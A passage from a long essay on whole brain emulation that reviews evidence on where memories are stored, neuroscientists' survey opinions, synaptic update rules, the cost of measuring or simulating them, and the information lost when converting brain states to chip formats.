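Multi-synaptic boutons also turned up in a study of artificial hibernation. Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*, taught mice to fear a particular setting or to find sugar pellets in a maze. They then put the mice into a hibernation-like state for two days by activating a group of neurons. The hippocampus lost more than half its synapses, regardless of spine size, and its neurons fired about 70 percent less, according to the University of Tsukuba's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026). Afterwards the mice remembered what they had learned as well as ever. The synapses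 that survived tended to be on multi-synaptic boutons or in tight clusters that belonged to the same memory.

The researchers compared these mice with others that received long anaesthesia and a drug that stops neurons from strengthening their synapses. The second group also lost many synapses, but these mice lost the clusters and the memory as well. Kazumasa Tanaka, one of the study's leaders, said in Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* that the architecture of the network seems to matter more than sturdy individual connections. That would help a scanning team, since a connectome records architecture more reliably than strength.

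*How memories may survive hibernation* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that the lost connections quickly grew back. Earlier work had found that spines on hippocampal neurons vanish in the cold and reappear in the same places on rewarming. The surviving clusters might guide this regrowth, but so might molecules that stay behind in the dendrite or the cell body. A scan made halfway through hibernation would show fewer than half of the synapses, and nobody knows whether that would be enough to reconstruct the memory. A human brain scan could have the same problem if a team chills the brain for long before fixing it. However, the researchers studied recent memories in the mouse hippocampus, so older memories in the cortex might behave differently.

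### What the size of a synapse reveals

If memories depend on the strength of synapses, the scan has to reveal strength, but an electron microscope shows only size and shape. Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, tested whether strength can be inferred from size. They recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of cortex, measured how strongly one drove the other, and then found the synapses between those two cells under the electron microscope. Larger synapses were stronger, and the relationship was roughly linear. The team also worked out that a synapse has several sites that can release packets of transmitter at the same moment. The conventional view had allowed only one packet, so synapses can probably vary their strength more than neuroscientists had thought, according to the University of Zurich's announcement.

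The shape of a dendritic spine also affects the strength of its signal. *Geometry and the Organizational Principle of Spine Synapses along a Dendrite* reports that, in the hippocampus, a spine with a larger head produces a larger current at the cell body, while a longer neck weakens the signal. A good structural scan would capture both head size and neck length.

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used synapse size to estimate how much information one synapse can store. They reconstructed a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus and looked for pairs of synapses that the same nerve fibre makes on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals, and the same cell has responded to them. If learning sets size precisely, the two spine heads should match, and any difference is noise.

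The spine heads in each pair matched very well in size. With a few pairs from two other animals, Bartol and colleagues had 17 in all, and the typical spread within a pair was only 8.3 percent of its average size. Across the whole block, spine heads varied 60-fold. Given the spread within pairs, each size has to be about 17 percent larger than the one before for the two to be told apart 69 percent of the time, a common threshold in perception research. About 26 such steps cover a 60-fold range, since 1.17²⁶ is roughly 60. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

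Later estimates are lower. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) sorted the spines from the same block into non-overlapping size classes. They found 24 classes, with an error of ±5.4 because the measure of noise still came from only ten pairs. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* used another method on data from several mammals and found between 4 and 10 distinguishable states. The last column of the table applies each estimate to the 100 trillion connections of a human brain.

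| Estimate | Distinguishable sizes | Bits per synapse | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | 26 | 4.7 | 59 terabytes |
| Samavat and colleagues | 24 | 4.1 to 4.59 | 51 to 57 terabytes |
| *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* | 4 to 10 | 1.9 to 3.4 | 24 to 43 terabytes |

All of these estimates are within the 100 terabytes needed to store one byte per connection, so storage isn't the difficulty. They also indicate how precisely a scan would have to measure each spine to lose nothing, but not how much of that precision the brain uses for memories. A team also can't read one synapse at a time and add up the results, because a network can spread one memory over many connections. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) calculates how much information pairs and larger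 groups of connections hold jointly in a simple artificial memory network.

### The case for storage inside the cell

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel points out that an animal may learn that food comes 20 seconds after a tone, or that its nest is 40 metres to the north, and can use these numbers in new calculations. The strength of a synapse is the combined result of everything that ever changed it, so he doubts that the rest of the brain could recover the 20 seconds from it. A computer stores a number where the processor can find it again. Gallistel thinks neurons must do something similar, most likely with molecules such as RNA, whose sequence of letters could encode the number. Such molecules are extremely compact. Each letter of RNA is one of four, so it can hold two bits, and three letters could hold more than the best estimate of what an entire synapse can hold.

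The usual reply to Gallistel's argument is that a network can store a number without keeping it in any one place. A large language model stores many dates and distances in its connection strengths, and no single connection contains any of them. This shows that the argument doesn't rule out synapses as the place where memories are stored, but it doesn't show which method evolved in brains.

The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman has proposed a compromise in which molecules inside neurons store the brain's model of how the world causes sensations, while synapses store the settings for quickly inferring the cause of a particular sensation. If he is right, a scan of only the molecules or only the synapses would be incomplete.

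There is some direct evidence that single cells can store memories. The Brain Preservation Foundation (2019), which promotes research on preserving brains, cites a 2014 experiment by Johansson and colleagues as a possible exception to the view that wiring and spine sizes are enough to explain long-term memory. Johansson's team stimulated the fibres leading to a Purkinje cell, a large output neuron of the cerebellum, and followed this with a second signal after a fixed delay. The cell learned to stop firing at about the time the second signal was due, although the stimulation of the fibres carried no information about the delay. The obvious explanation is that the cell, or something very close to it, had stored the interval.

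The most famous evidence comes from the laboratory of David Glanzman, a neurobiologist who studies sea slugs. In 2018 Alexis Bédécarrats and others there gave slugs repeated electric shocks to the tail. This sensitises the slugs, so they stay contracted for much longer than usual when touched later. The researchers extracted RNA from the nervous systems of the shocked slugs and injected it into slugs that had never been shocked. A day later the recipients also stayed contracted for a long time when touched, while slugs given RNA from unshocked donors did not. A drug that blocks the addition of methyl groups to DNA, one of the main kinds of chemical mark, prevented the effect. In a dish, RNA from shocked slugs made sensory neurons more excitable, but not motor neurons.

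Critics replied that the experiment had transferred a state of alarm, which a hormone can also do. Sensitisation makes an animal generally jumpier but records very little about what happened to it. To show that RNA carries the content of a memory, a team would have to train two groups of animals to fear different things and find that each group's recipients feared the same thing as their donors. The injected RNA might also have worked by changing the recipients' synapses, in which case the new memory was still synaptic. Neuroscientists were also cautious because claims in the 1960s that flatworms could acquire memories from other flatworms had not held up.

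One long-standing objection to synaptic storage is that the proteins at a synapse wear out in days or weeks, while memories can last a lifetime. There is now a plausible answer. PsyPost's *Scientists discover glue that holds memory together in fascinating neuroscience breakthrough* reports that a protein called KIBRA attaches to synapses that were active during learning and helps an enzyme, PKMζ, stay there and keep them strong. As individual molecules wear out, the cell can replace them one at a time without losing the arrangement.

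Recent work suggests that changes outside the synapses also support memory. In 2025 Johannes Gräff's laboratory in Switzerland used a modified version of the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change the chemical marks on one gene, Arc, in the neurons that held a mouse's fear memory. Silencing the gene weakened the memory, activating it strengthened the memory, and the researchers could reverse the change in the same animal. But Arc helps regulate the receptors at synapses, so the marks may control how well a memory works without storing its content. Also in 2025, Jun Nagai's laboratory in Japan found that a strong emotional experience primes certain astrocytes for days, so that they respond if the experience is repeated. Interfering with these astrocytes made the memory less stable. A scan that ignored both the marks and the astrocytes would probably preserve the content of most memories but lose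 some information about how firmly the person held them.

That is close to Byrnes's position. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he says that Gershman, Glanzman and Gallistel go much too far, and he accepts the conventional view that human learning mainly changes synapses. But he doesn't accept that storage in the nucleus is absent, or so slight that an emulation could leave it out and behave the same. The Arc experiment and the Purkinje cell findings support this weaker claim that nuclear storage matters, but do little to support the stronger claims of Gershman, Glanzman and Gallistel.

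If most memory is stored inside cells, an emulation built from wiring alone would be missing most of the person's memories. If Byrnes is right, it might have those memories but still react wrongly in ways that are hard to trace.

### What neuroscientists think

In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed people who had published on engrams and people who had presented at COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference. They offered the engram experts $75 and the COSYNE presenters $20. Of the people they reached, 33 engram experts (12.1 percent) and 279 COSYNE presenters (7.3 percent) responded, and 230 of the 312 finished the survey. People interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory.

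Most respondents (70.5 percent) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". Yet only 45.6 percent thought that anyone could, even in principle, read a specific, non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain that included the state of every molecule, and 32.1 percent disagreed. Such a map would be far more detailed than any connectome. When asked what else might be needed to read the memory, respondents most often chose recordings of changing neural activity (46.5 percent).

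They also disagreed about how fine the detail must be. A majority thought that reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. This is compatible with the 70.5 percent figure, because a person can believe both that synapses hold most of a memory and that nobody could decode them without knowing which receptors they contain.

The median respondent gave a 41 percent chance that a brain perfectly preserved with aldehydes and then stored at low temperature would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Few answers were near that figure, and they clustered instead around 75 percent and 10 percent. The median was 30 percent among engram experts and 50 percent in the conference group, but there were so few experts that the difference could be due to chance.

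For a full emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories, the median estimate was 40 percent if the team had only general data on how the species' neurons behave. It rose to 62 percent if researchers had recorded from that individual's brain cells before preservation. This is discouraging for human emulation, because nobody can make such recordings throughout a living human brain. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of a human emulation by about 2125 and of a mouse emulation by 2065. The question did not ask respondents to assume that AGI would do the research.

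### Reading a memory from a dead brain

As of December 2026, no one has publicly reported reading a specific memory from a static scan. The fly models that predicted feeding and grooming don't count, because those behaviors are instinctive. Aspirational Neuroscience, a group run by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, offers $100,000 to whoever first reads a memory this way, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025), a recorded panel discussion.

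This test would show more than tagging experiments can. When researchers reactivate a memory with light, they can rely on the living brain for whatever they don't understand about how the memory works. Someone reading a dead brain has only the scan. Suppose one team trains animals and preserves their brains, and a second team works out from the images what each animal learned, without being told. Then the scan must have contained the memory, and the second team must have understood the code well enough to read it. Any emulation needs a scan that contains the memories, and Byrnes's preferred route also needs something like the second team's understanding of the code.

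Songbirds are a promising place to start. A young zebra finch learns a song and sings it for the rest of its life. According to one theory, neurons in a region called HVC pace the song by forming a chain in which each group sets off the next. If so, the wiring might show how many syllables the song has and how long each one lasts, and researchers could count the bits they had recovered without scanning the whole brain. But one member of the panel guessed that the chain would turn out not to exist, and another wanted the harder test of distinguishing several memories in the same animal. According to *Research Group Circuits of Birdsong*, the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence's description of a laboratory working on this problem, nobody clearly understands how wiring encodes even the simplest learned behaviour.

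Tracing errors that proofreaders miss could hide the memory. Healthy brains also differ for reasons unrelated to learning, so researchers must know what ordinary variation looks like before they call any difference a memory. It is also unclear how precisely they must measure each synapse. One speaker on the panel thought a single bit, recording whether the synapse is large or small, might be enough. The same speaker mentioned other laboratories' work on the hippocampus suggesting that researchers may need 10 or 14 bits, more than any estimate in the table.

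A failed attempt to read the song would be hard to interpret, because the memory might lie outside the synapses, but the team might equally have used the wrong theory of the circuit or a map with too many mistakes. Adding information in stages would help. E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops scanning methods, can already identify 24 proteins in the same tissue in which it traces neurons. If a team could not read the song from wiring and synapse sizes but could once those proteins were visible, it would know what to stain for in a human brain. If proteins didn't help either, the next things to measure would be RNA and the marks on DNA. Even a clear success would only show how a motor skill is stored, and a person's memory of a particular afternoon may be encoded differently.

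## Supplying the rules by which a brain changes

Even a scan that contains every memory shows the brain at a single moment. To run it, a team must know how each neuron responds to its input and how those responses change with experience. These processes differ enormously in speed. Zanichelli and colleagues put the range at twelve orders of magnitude or more, from electrical activity that takes milliseconds to physical changes that take decades. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides them up roughly like this:

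| Timescale | What changes |
|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Voltages and spikes, as each neuron responds to its input |
| Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Synapses that have just been active become briefly stronger or weaker |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses become stronger or weaker for a long time |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear |

Fast signalling consists of spikes and brief changes at synapses. For decades, researchers have known the equations for how signals travel through a neuron, and fairly simple models reproduce real neurons' spikes wherever there are recordings to check them against. Researchers still don't know how much detail to include in the models. Modelling a neuron as several connected compartments takes about 100 times as much computing as modelling it as a single point.

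Update rules specify exactly how neurons and synapses change over seconds to weeks. The slower the change, the more molecules it involves and the less biologists know about it.

### What a frozen emulation could do

A frozen emulation has fast signalling, but its synapses do not change in the long term. It could probably follow a sentence to the end, because ongoing activity and brief changes at synapses can hold the beginning for long enough. It could also recall the person's childhood, if the scan had captured those memories. But it could not store a new conversation, and would lose it once its activity had moved on. According to the memo, such an emulation might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

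That limit may be too strict. People with damage to the hippocampus on both sides can hold a sensible conversation, though they forget it within minutes, and can still be recognisably themselves decades after the damage. However, synapses elsewhere in their brains still change, which lets them learn new skills. Their neurons also still adjust their own sensitivity to keep their firing within a normal range. A frozen emulation would lack these adjustments, so small errors in its activity could build up.

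Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum criteria for an emulation include the growth and removal of connections, so a model whose connections are fixed doesn't qualify. No existing model of a whole animal comes close to meeting that requirement. The memo reports that the most advanced one, a simulated worm called BAAIWorm, moves like a worm but has fixed synapses and cannot learn. The main obstacle is that researchers don't know the rules by which brains change. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, since adding long-term changes would only about double the memory and processing that an emulation needs.

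### Learning across a gap of hours

The review *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes some synapses in the hippocampus that grow stronger after a single large calcium signal in the receiving cell's dendrites, even if the input arrived a second or more before or after the signal. This rule differs from textbook accounts of learning, which usually involve two neurons repeatedly firing within a fraction of a second of each other.

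In conditioned taste aversion, the gap between the two events can last hours. An animal that tastes something new and later feels sick will avoid that taste from then on, often after one experience. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), in *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, gave rats water sweetened with saccharin and then, between 1 and 20 hours later, injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rats learned to avoid saccharin when the gap was up to 8 hours, but not when it was 20. They also didn't learn to avoid it when the nausea came an hour before the saccharin.

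The aversion was weaker when rats became sick more than about three hours after drinking. Rats that became sick within three hours didn't lose their aversion until the seventh test, while those that became sick after four to eight hours lost it by the fourth. With a weaker dose of lithium chloride, rats learned the aversion when the delay was four hours but not when it was five. Adaikkan and Rosenblum concluded that a new taste leaves two traces in the brain, a strong one lasting about three hours and a weak one lasting up to eight.

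They linked the strong trace to an enzyme called CaMKII in the insular cortex, a region that processes taste. Calcium entering a neuron switches the enzyme on. Its subunits then attach phosphate groups to one another, which keeps them active after the calcium has gone. In rats that had tasted saccharin, levels of this self-activated form were raised from half an hour to three hours afterwards, but not at five or eight hours. Injecting a CaMKII inhibitor into the insular cortex 25 minutes after the rats began drinking weakened the aversion, whether the sickness came at three hours or at five. Injecting it four hours after the taste had no effect when the sickness came at five.

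The weak trace therefore seems to need CaMKII at the start, but something else must maintain it. Even the strong trace is not fully explained. Blocking CaMKII at two hours, when its activity was still raised, made no difference when the sickness came at three hours. Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes a separate molecular mechanism for each trace, but Adaikkan and Rosenblum tied only the strong trace to a particular molecular pathway.

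Newer work on mice suggests that part of the explanation lies in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) let mice drink grape Kool-Aid and made them feel sick half an hour later, either with lithium chloride or by stimulating the brainstem neurons that signal sickness. They recorded from the same cells in the central amygdala throughout. The new flavour activated 34 percent of these cells, which then became much less active. The sickness signal reactivated mainly the cells that had responded to the flavour. Two days later, the cells that had reacted most strongly to the sickness signal responded more strongly to the flavour.

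Continuous firing evidently did not bridge the half hour, so something else must have marked the right cells. It was possibly a slow chemical change like the one in the insular cortex, although half an hour is a much shorter gap than eight hours. The full rule also depends on more than the cells that store the memory. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* reports that silencing a class of brainstem neurons only while animals were drinking was enough to prevent the aversion. Taste learning also requires the insular cortex to make new proteins, and it involves dopamine and several other transmitters (Yiannakas and Rosenblum, 2017, *The Insula and Taste Learning*).

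An emulated person could live without taste aversion, but Byrnes uses it as a warning to anyone trying to measure how neurons work. A laboratory might assume that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds, when it also depends on what happened five hours ago. Two apparently identical neurons would then respond differently to the same input, and the data would make no sense. Byrnes suspects that ordinary thinking has similar hidden dependencies, because a concept seems easier to use if you thought about it three hours ago than if you last did so yesterday. This remains a guess, because he could not find the paper he remembered on the mechanism.

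### How much brain-like AGI would help

An AGI developer who wanted a system to connect a meal with a later illness could have it keep a log of recent meals, but an emulation team needs the human mechanism or something that behaves enough like it.

Brain-like AGI would still help a great deal, because its developers would have a working learning algorithm and would know roughly what a change at a synapse is for. For example, if they knew that a circuit has to keep a record of an event until its consequences arrive, they could look for whatever stores that record and check whether their model keeps it long enough.

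Many different rules can do the same job. *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* describes a computer search for rules that let a network of spiking neurons tell familiar inputs from new ones. Two searches from the same starting point found two quite different rules that both worked. The settings within each rule were related in similar ways, which might help researchers narrow down the possibilities. Even so, an AGI's success at a task does not show that it learns by the brain's rule.

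An AGI also does not need a learning rule that depends on stress hormones or sleep. If a team put the AGI's rule into an emulation, the emulation would start with the person's memories but learn from new experience differently than the person would. It might learn too readily from a single bad day, or overwrite old memories that the human rule would have protected. Using machine learning to train substitutes for the missing rules would carry the same risk. An AGI built from language models would not supply a brain-like rule at all.

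### How exact the rules have to be

The author of the memo thinks that small molecular errors in the update rules would matter, and gives four main pieces of evidence:

- SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, change people's behaviour and how they process emotions.
- Benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, make it harder to form new memories.
- COMT is an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. People have different versions of it that differ by a single amino acid, and this measurably affects their style of thinking.
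- Lack of sleep badly disrupts the process that makes new memories last, partly by interfering with the making of proteins.

By contrast, the author takes people's resilience to brain injury as a sign that fast signalling is fairly robust. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules would then be coherent but altered, like a person who had taken a drug for years. It might also end up in states that no living brain can reach.

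The evidence does not neatly separate update rules from fast signalling. Benzodiazepines strengthen fast inhibition between neurons, so they affect memory through fast signalling. COMT influences dopamine levels, which matter for moment-to-moment thinking as well as learning. SSRIs are a better example, because they act on serotonin within hours but usually take weeks to improve mood. Sleep loss is probably the best example of the four.

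The comparison with brain injury is also uneven, because an injury destroys tissue in particular places while a drug affects the same kind of molecule throughout the brain. General anaesthetics show that fast signalling isn't robust to brain-wide changes either. An error in an emulation's update rules would be present everywhere, so drugs are a reasonable guide to what it might do.

Simulations of a single synapse offer more direct evidence. In *A spatial model of autophosphorylation of CaMKII*, Bartol, Ordyan and colleagues (2025) modelled a dendritic spine containing 720 subunits of CaMKII and 12 molecules of PP1, an enzyme that switches CaMKII off. They stimulated the synapse in two rounds. Cutting PP1 to about six molecules raised the number of subunits still switched on at the start of the second round from 90 to 192. Individual runs varied a lot by chance, so real synapses must tolerate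 noise. This noise tends to average out over thousands of synapses, but a wrong value for PP1 would push all of them in the same direction.

An emulation with imperfect rules could still be useful. Many people take SSRIs for years and are still recognizable to their friends. Both common versions of COMT occur in healthy people, so choosing the wrong one would produce an emulation within the normal human range. That might be good enough for a neuroscientist who wants a working human brain to study, but it is less reassuring to someone who hopes to survive as the emulation, or who chose whom to emulate based on their judgement.

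### One set of rules for everyone

The usual hope is that people differ mostly in their wiring, and that everyone's synapses change in much the same way. The memo takes this view too, despite the COMT example. If this is right, researchers would have to work out the rules only once, and every later emulation could use them.

People probably share many of the rules by which their brains change. CaMKII, for example, works the same way in everyone. People may differ in how much of it each synapse contains, how much PP1 counteracts it and which version of COMT clears away the dopamine. Some of these differences come from the genome, which a team could read from a blood sample taken before death. The memo's author suggests inferring a person's particular proteins from their genes, and their update rules from those proteins. If the rules come from molecular simulations, a team could rerun the simulations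 with that person's proteins. If they come from experiments, the team might need to test neurons with many genetic backgrounds.

Other differences arise during a person's life, for example from years of stress or medication, and the genome does not record them. The review *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* argues that animals can achieve very similar learning through different combinations of molecular changes. This implies that the mechanism may vary between animals, and even from one occasion to the next. As with the ion channels in Marder's crabs, the team might then need molecular data from the scanned brain itself, even if no memories are stored inside cells.

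The rules also vary within a brain, and even within a neuron. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) trained mice to fear a sound and recorded from neurons in the auditory cortex. After training, the outermost dendrites responded more strongly to sound, but the dendrites near the cell body did not. According to *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, learning can also change a dendrite's ion channels and how easily the dendrite produces its own spikes. A rule that covers only synapse strength would miss those changes.

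### Measuring the rules in grown neurons

The most direct way to learn the rules is to experiment on human neurons grown from stem cells. Researchers would wait for the neurons to mature, stimulate them in a particular way with particular chemicals present, and fix them after a set time. They would then stain the neurons and measure what had changed. Fixing kills a neuron, so each one can be measured at only one moment, and following a change over ten moments would take at least ten neurons.

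The memo estimates the cost of a campaign lasting about a year:

| Measurements | Microscopes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | About $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | About $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $500 million to $1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5 billion to $10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | $500 billion to $1 trillion |

These figures are rough. Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices with the detailed estimates, and the memo's author describes them as less polished than the main text. A million measurements would cost little compared with the billions of dollars needed for microscopes to scan a human brain, but a hundred million would probably cost more than the scan.

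Nobody knows how many measurements are needed. Researchers used only hundreds of recordings to work out the classic curves relating spike timing to changes in one type of synapse. Detailed models of a single signalling pathway have taken thousands or tens of thousands of measurements. But no one has tried to learn the full update rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has somewhere between 100 and 1,000 types. If each type follows its own simple rules, a million measurements might be enough.

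The number of measurements needed rises quickly if the rules depend on context. Suppose a team wants to test 10 patterns of stimulation, 10 waiting times and 5 levels each of dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine. That makes 62,500 combinations, or 62.5 million measurements for 1,000 types of neuron, without repeating any or accounting for what the neuron was doing five hours earlier. A good theory of what each circuit does would let the team skip most of these combinations, and such a theory is perhaps the most valuable thing brain-like AGI could contribute.

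Extra money would not make the neurons grow faster. Each batch takes one to three months to mature, and the team would want a second batch to check the rules derived from the first. Rules that operate over weeks also take weeks to observe. The results might still be misleading, because neurons in a dish receive no hormones from a body and do not go through sleep. Most of the evidence comes from slices of real brain, and even for those, *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* notes that it is unclear whether rules found with precisely repeated stimulation hold under the irregular activity of a living brain.

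Recordings from living animals could help to check these rules. Electron microscopes need dead tissue, but light microscopes can follow some living synapses over time. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* (2026) tracked inhibitory synapses in the mouse hippocampus over two weeks. Learning to fear something reorganised these synapses on the dendrites but made them more stable at the start of the axon, the fibre that carries the neuron's output. Such images show the location and size of synapses and when they appear and disappear, but very little of the chemistry that controls them.

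Researchers can also infer these rules from recorded activity. The method in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* adjusts a candidate rule until a model's firing or behaviour changes as an animal's does during learning. It uses the whole course of learning, while some earlier methods compared only the beginning and the end. Several rules may still fit equally well, especially if the recordings cover few neurons.

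### Simulating the molecules instead

A team could avoid some of the laboratory work by simulating the molecules in a synapse and observing how it changes. Each simulation would show every molecule at every moment, so it might be worth 10 to 100 physical measurements, by the memo's estimate.

The problem is computing time. Bartol and colleagues ran 50 simulations of their spine on a cluster of 50 computers. Each run covered 11 seconds of the synapse's life, and the set took 7 to 10 days. The memo converts this to about 2,400 core-hours for ten seconds of one spine, which implies about ten processor cores working on each run. At that speed, following CaMKII for the three hours that mattered in Adaikkan and Rosenblum's rats would take about 19 to 27 years. More computers would allow more runs at once, but each run would take just as long unless someone found a way to split it among them.

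Bartol and colleagues also simulated only one of a synapse's signalling pathways. Allowing for longer periods and more pathways, the memo estimates that a useful simulation would cost $20,000 to $2 million, even if someone adapts the software to run on AI chips. A million simulations would therefore cost $20 billion to $2 trillion. A single physical measurement, by comparison, would cost $30 to $100.

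Less detailed simulations are much faster. *β-adrenergic signaling broadly contributes to LTP induction* (2017) simulated 15 minutes of a dendrite with one spine in four and a half days on one processor. That is more than a hundred times as fast as Bartol and colleagues' model, although the two simulations included different molecules and ran on different hardware. The faster program counts the molecules in each small region instead of tracking each one. Bartol and colleagues argue that such shortcuts cannot fully capture CaMKII, which has 12 subunits with about 18 possible states each, giving 18¹², or roughly a million billion, combinations.

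AI researchers might find better shortcuts that reduce both the number of simulations and the computation each one needs, whereas in the laboratory they could mainly reduce the number of experiments. But simulations also need accurate measurements. Bartol and colleagues combined four earlier models whose settings came mostly from years of laboratory work, and they still could not answer one question by computing. Once CaMKII is active, the protein calmodulin binds to it very tightly. If the bound calmodulin keeps PP1 away, CaMKII could stay active for up to ten times as long. They recommend testing this with purified proteins in the laboratory.

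## Moving memories from neurons to chips

Once a team has a person's memories and the rules by which neurons change, it must choose what form the memories will take in a computer. Byrnes's first reason for delay arises at this step, because chips and neurons may suit different formats.

A synapse stores its strength in the same place where it passes on signals, so all of the brain's synapses can work at once. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while the rate at which memory delivers data has grown only 1.6-fold. Over ten years, that makes processing about 240 times faster and memory about 10 times faster. Chips therefore work best on large, regular tables of numbers that they can fetch in order and use many times. They handle simulated neurons poorly, since each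 spike affects about 2,000 synapses whose strengths may be scattered across memory.

The 2026 memo that priced the measurement of update rules illustrates the penalty with the H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second when it multiplies large tables of numbers, but at most 1.3 × 10¹⁴ at the same numerical precision when it does the irregular work of simulating neurons.

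An engineer who understood what a piece of cortex computes would probably rewrite that computation to suit the chip. In the comments on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, one reader argued that no existing hardware could run a human brain, mainly because of its memory limits. Byrnes disagreed, at least for a team that has worked out the brain's algorithms, because it could rewrite them to run as efficiently as possible on ordinary chips. An AGI could learn in the rewritten format, but an emulation team would have to convert the person's memories to it.

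### When a conversion loses information

A conversion is exact if every state in the old format has its own state in the new one and the new version changes in step with the old. If several old states become the same new state, the conversion loses information, because nobody can tell which of them the person had. Changing in step means that converting today's state and running it for a week gives the same result as running the original for a week and then converting it.

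Two formats can look completely different and still hold the same information. Swapping two neurons in an artificial network, along with all their connections, moves many of the network's parameters but doesn't change what it does. Gwern's essay *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* notes that networks with no parameter in common are often almost the same after this kind of reordering.

A made-up example shows how a loss can go unnoticed. Suppose that a synapse has a strength w and a hidden stable level c, and that w drifts towards c according to

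w(t) = c + (w − c)e^(−t),

where t is the time in days. Two synapses both have a strength of 0.8 today, but one has c = 0.1 and the other has c = 0.9. A format that stores only w makes them identical. The team then has to guess the stable level, and might choose 0.5 for both.

| Time after conversion | Original with c = 0.1 | Original with c = 0.9 | Both copies, with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
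| 1 hour | 0.771 | 0.804 | 0.788 |
| 1 day | 0.358 | 0.863 | 0.610 |
| 3 days | 0.135 | 0.895 | 0.515 |

At the moment of conversion, the copies are perfect. After an hour, the two originals differ by about 4 percent, less than the natural mismatch that Bartol and colleagues found between pairs of synapses with the same history. After three days, one original has almost faded and the other is stronger than before, while both copies are about halfway between them. If the drift were 30 times slower, the originals would still be at 0.73 and 0.81 after three days, and the error would take months to develop fully. In a real synapse, c might depend on something like the amount of KIBRA holding PKMζ in place, which measuring the synapse's size might not reveal.

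The chip can avoid the loss by storing c as well as w. It could instead store w and its current rate of change, which is −0.7 per day for one synapse and +0.1 for the other. The rate equals c − w, so adding it to w gives the exact stable level, c.

A conversion can merge two states without harm if they would always lead to the same behaviour. Estimates of how many synapse sizes a brain can distinguish suggest that a chip could round those sizes quite coarsely. However, a team can only round safely if it knows which differences don't affect behaviour.

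Rounding has already caused trouble of this kind in language models. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) studied models that had been trained to forget certain material. Engineers often shrink a model by rounding its parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Rounding to 8 bits per parameter (256 possible values) changed the models' behavior little, but rounding to 4 bits (16 possible values) brought back knowledge they had apparently lost.

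The training had changed most parameters only slightly, so the original and altered numbers usually rounded to the same value. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that rounding to N bits divides a parameter's range into 2^N intervals and stores every number within an interval as the same value. If the parameters are spread evenly, a change half as wide as an interval leaves a parameter in its old interval about half the time, and smaller changes do so more often. The intervals are 16 times as wide at 4 bits as at 8 bits.

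The rounded models kept most of their general abilities but lost the effects of a late round of small changes. Similarly, if a person's recent experiences had changed many synapses slightly, a coarse format might preserve their language and old habits but lose much of their memory of the last year.

### Knowledge that suits only one machine

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described a more basic difficulty, which he called "mortal computation". The knowledge in an ordinary program outlasts the machine because any computer of the right type can run a copy. Hinton considered hardware whose learned parameters "are only useful for that specific hardware instance" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024), so the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

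*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains how a network's learned parameters could come to suit only one manufactured device. Hardware can save a lot of energy by using the physics of its components to do a calculation directly. But the components vary slightly from device to device, and the network learns parameters that compensate for the variations in its own device.

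Brains probably have the same problem. Suppose one neuron is twice as excitable as a standard model neuron, and the brain has learned a synapse of strength 0.4 where a standard neuron would need 0.8. If a team copies the 0.4 into a standard neuron, the signal will be half as strong as it should be. If the team has measured the neuron's excitability, it can multiply the 0.4 by two, and the conversion is exact, at least in this simple case. Real corrections would probably be more complicated, judging by the variety of ion channels in Marder's crabs.

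Hinton's argument therefore doesn't rule out emulation, but it makes measuring the synapses alone much less useful. The hardware that runs the emulation may also cause trouble. The review notes that many brain-inspired learning methods suit analogue hardware better than digital chips. If brain-like AGI ran best on analogue devices, each with its own quirks, a team using them for emulation would have to adjust the person's memories to each device.

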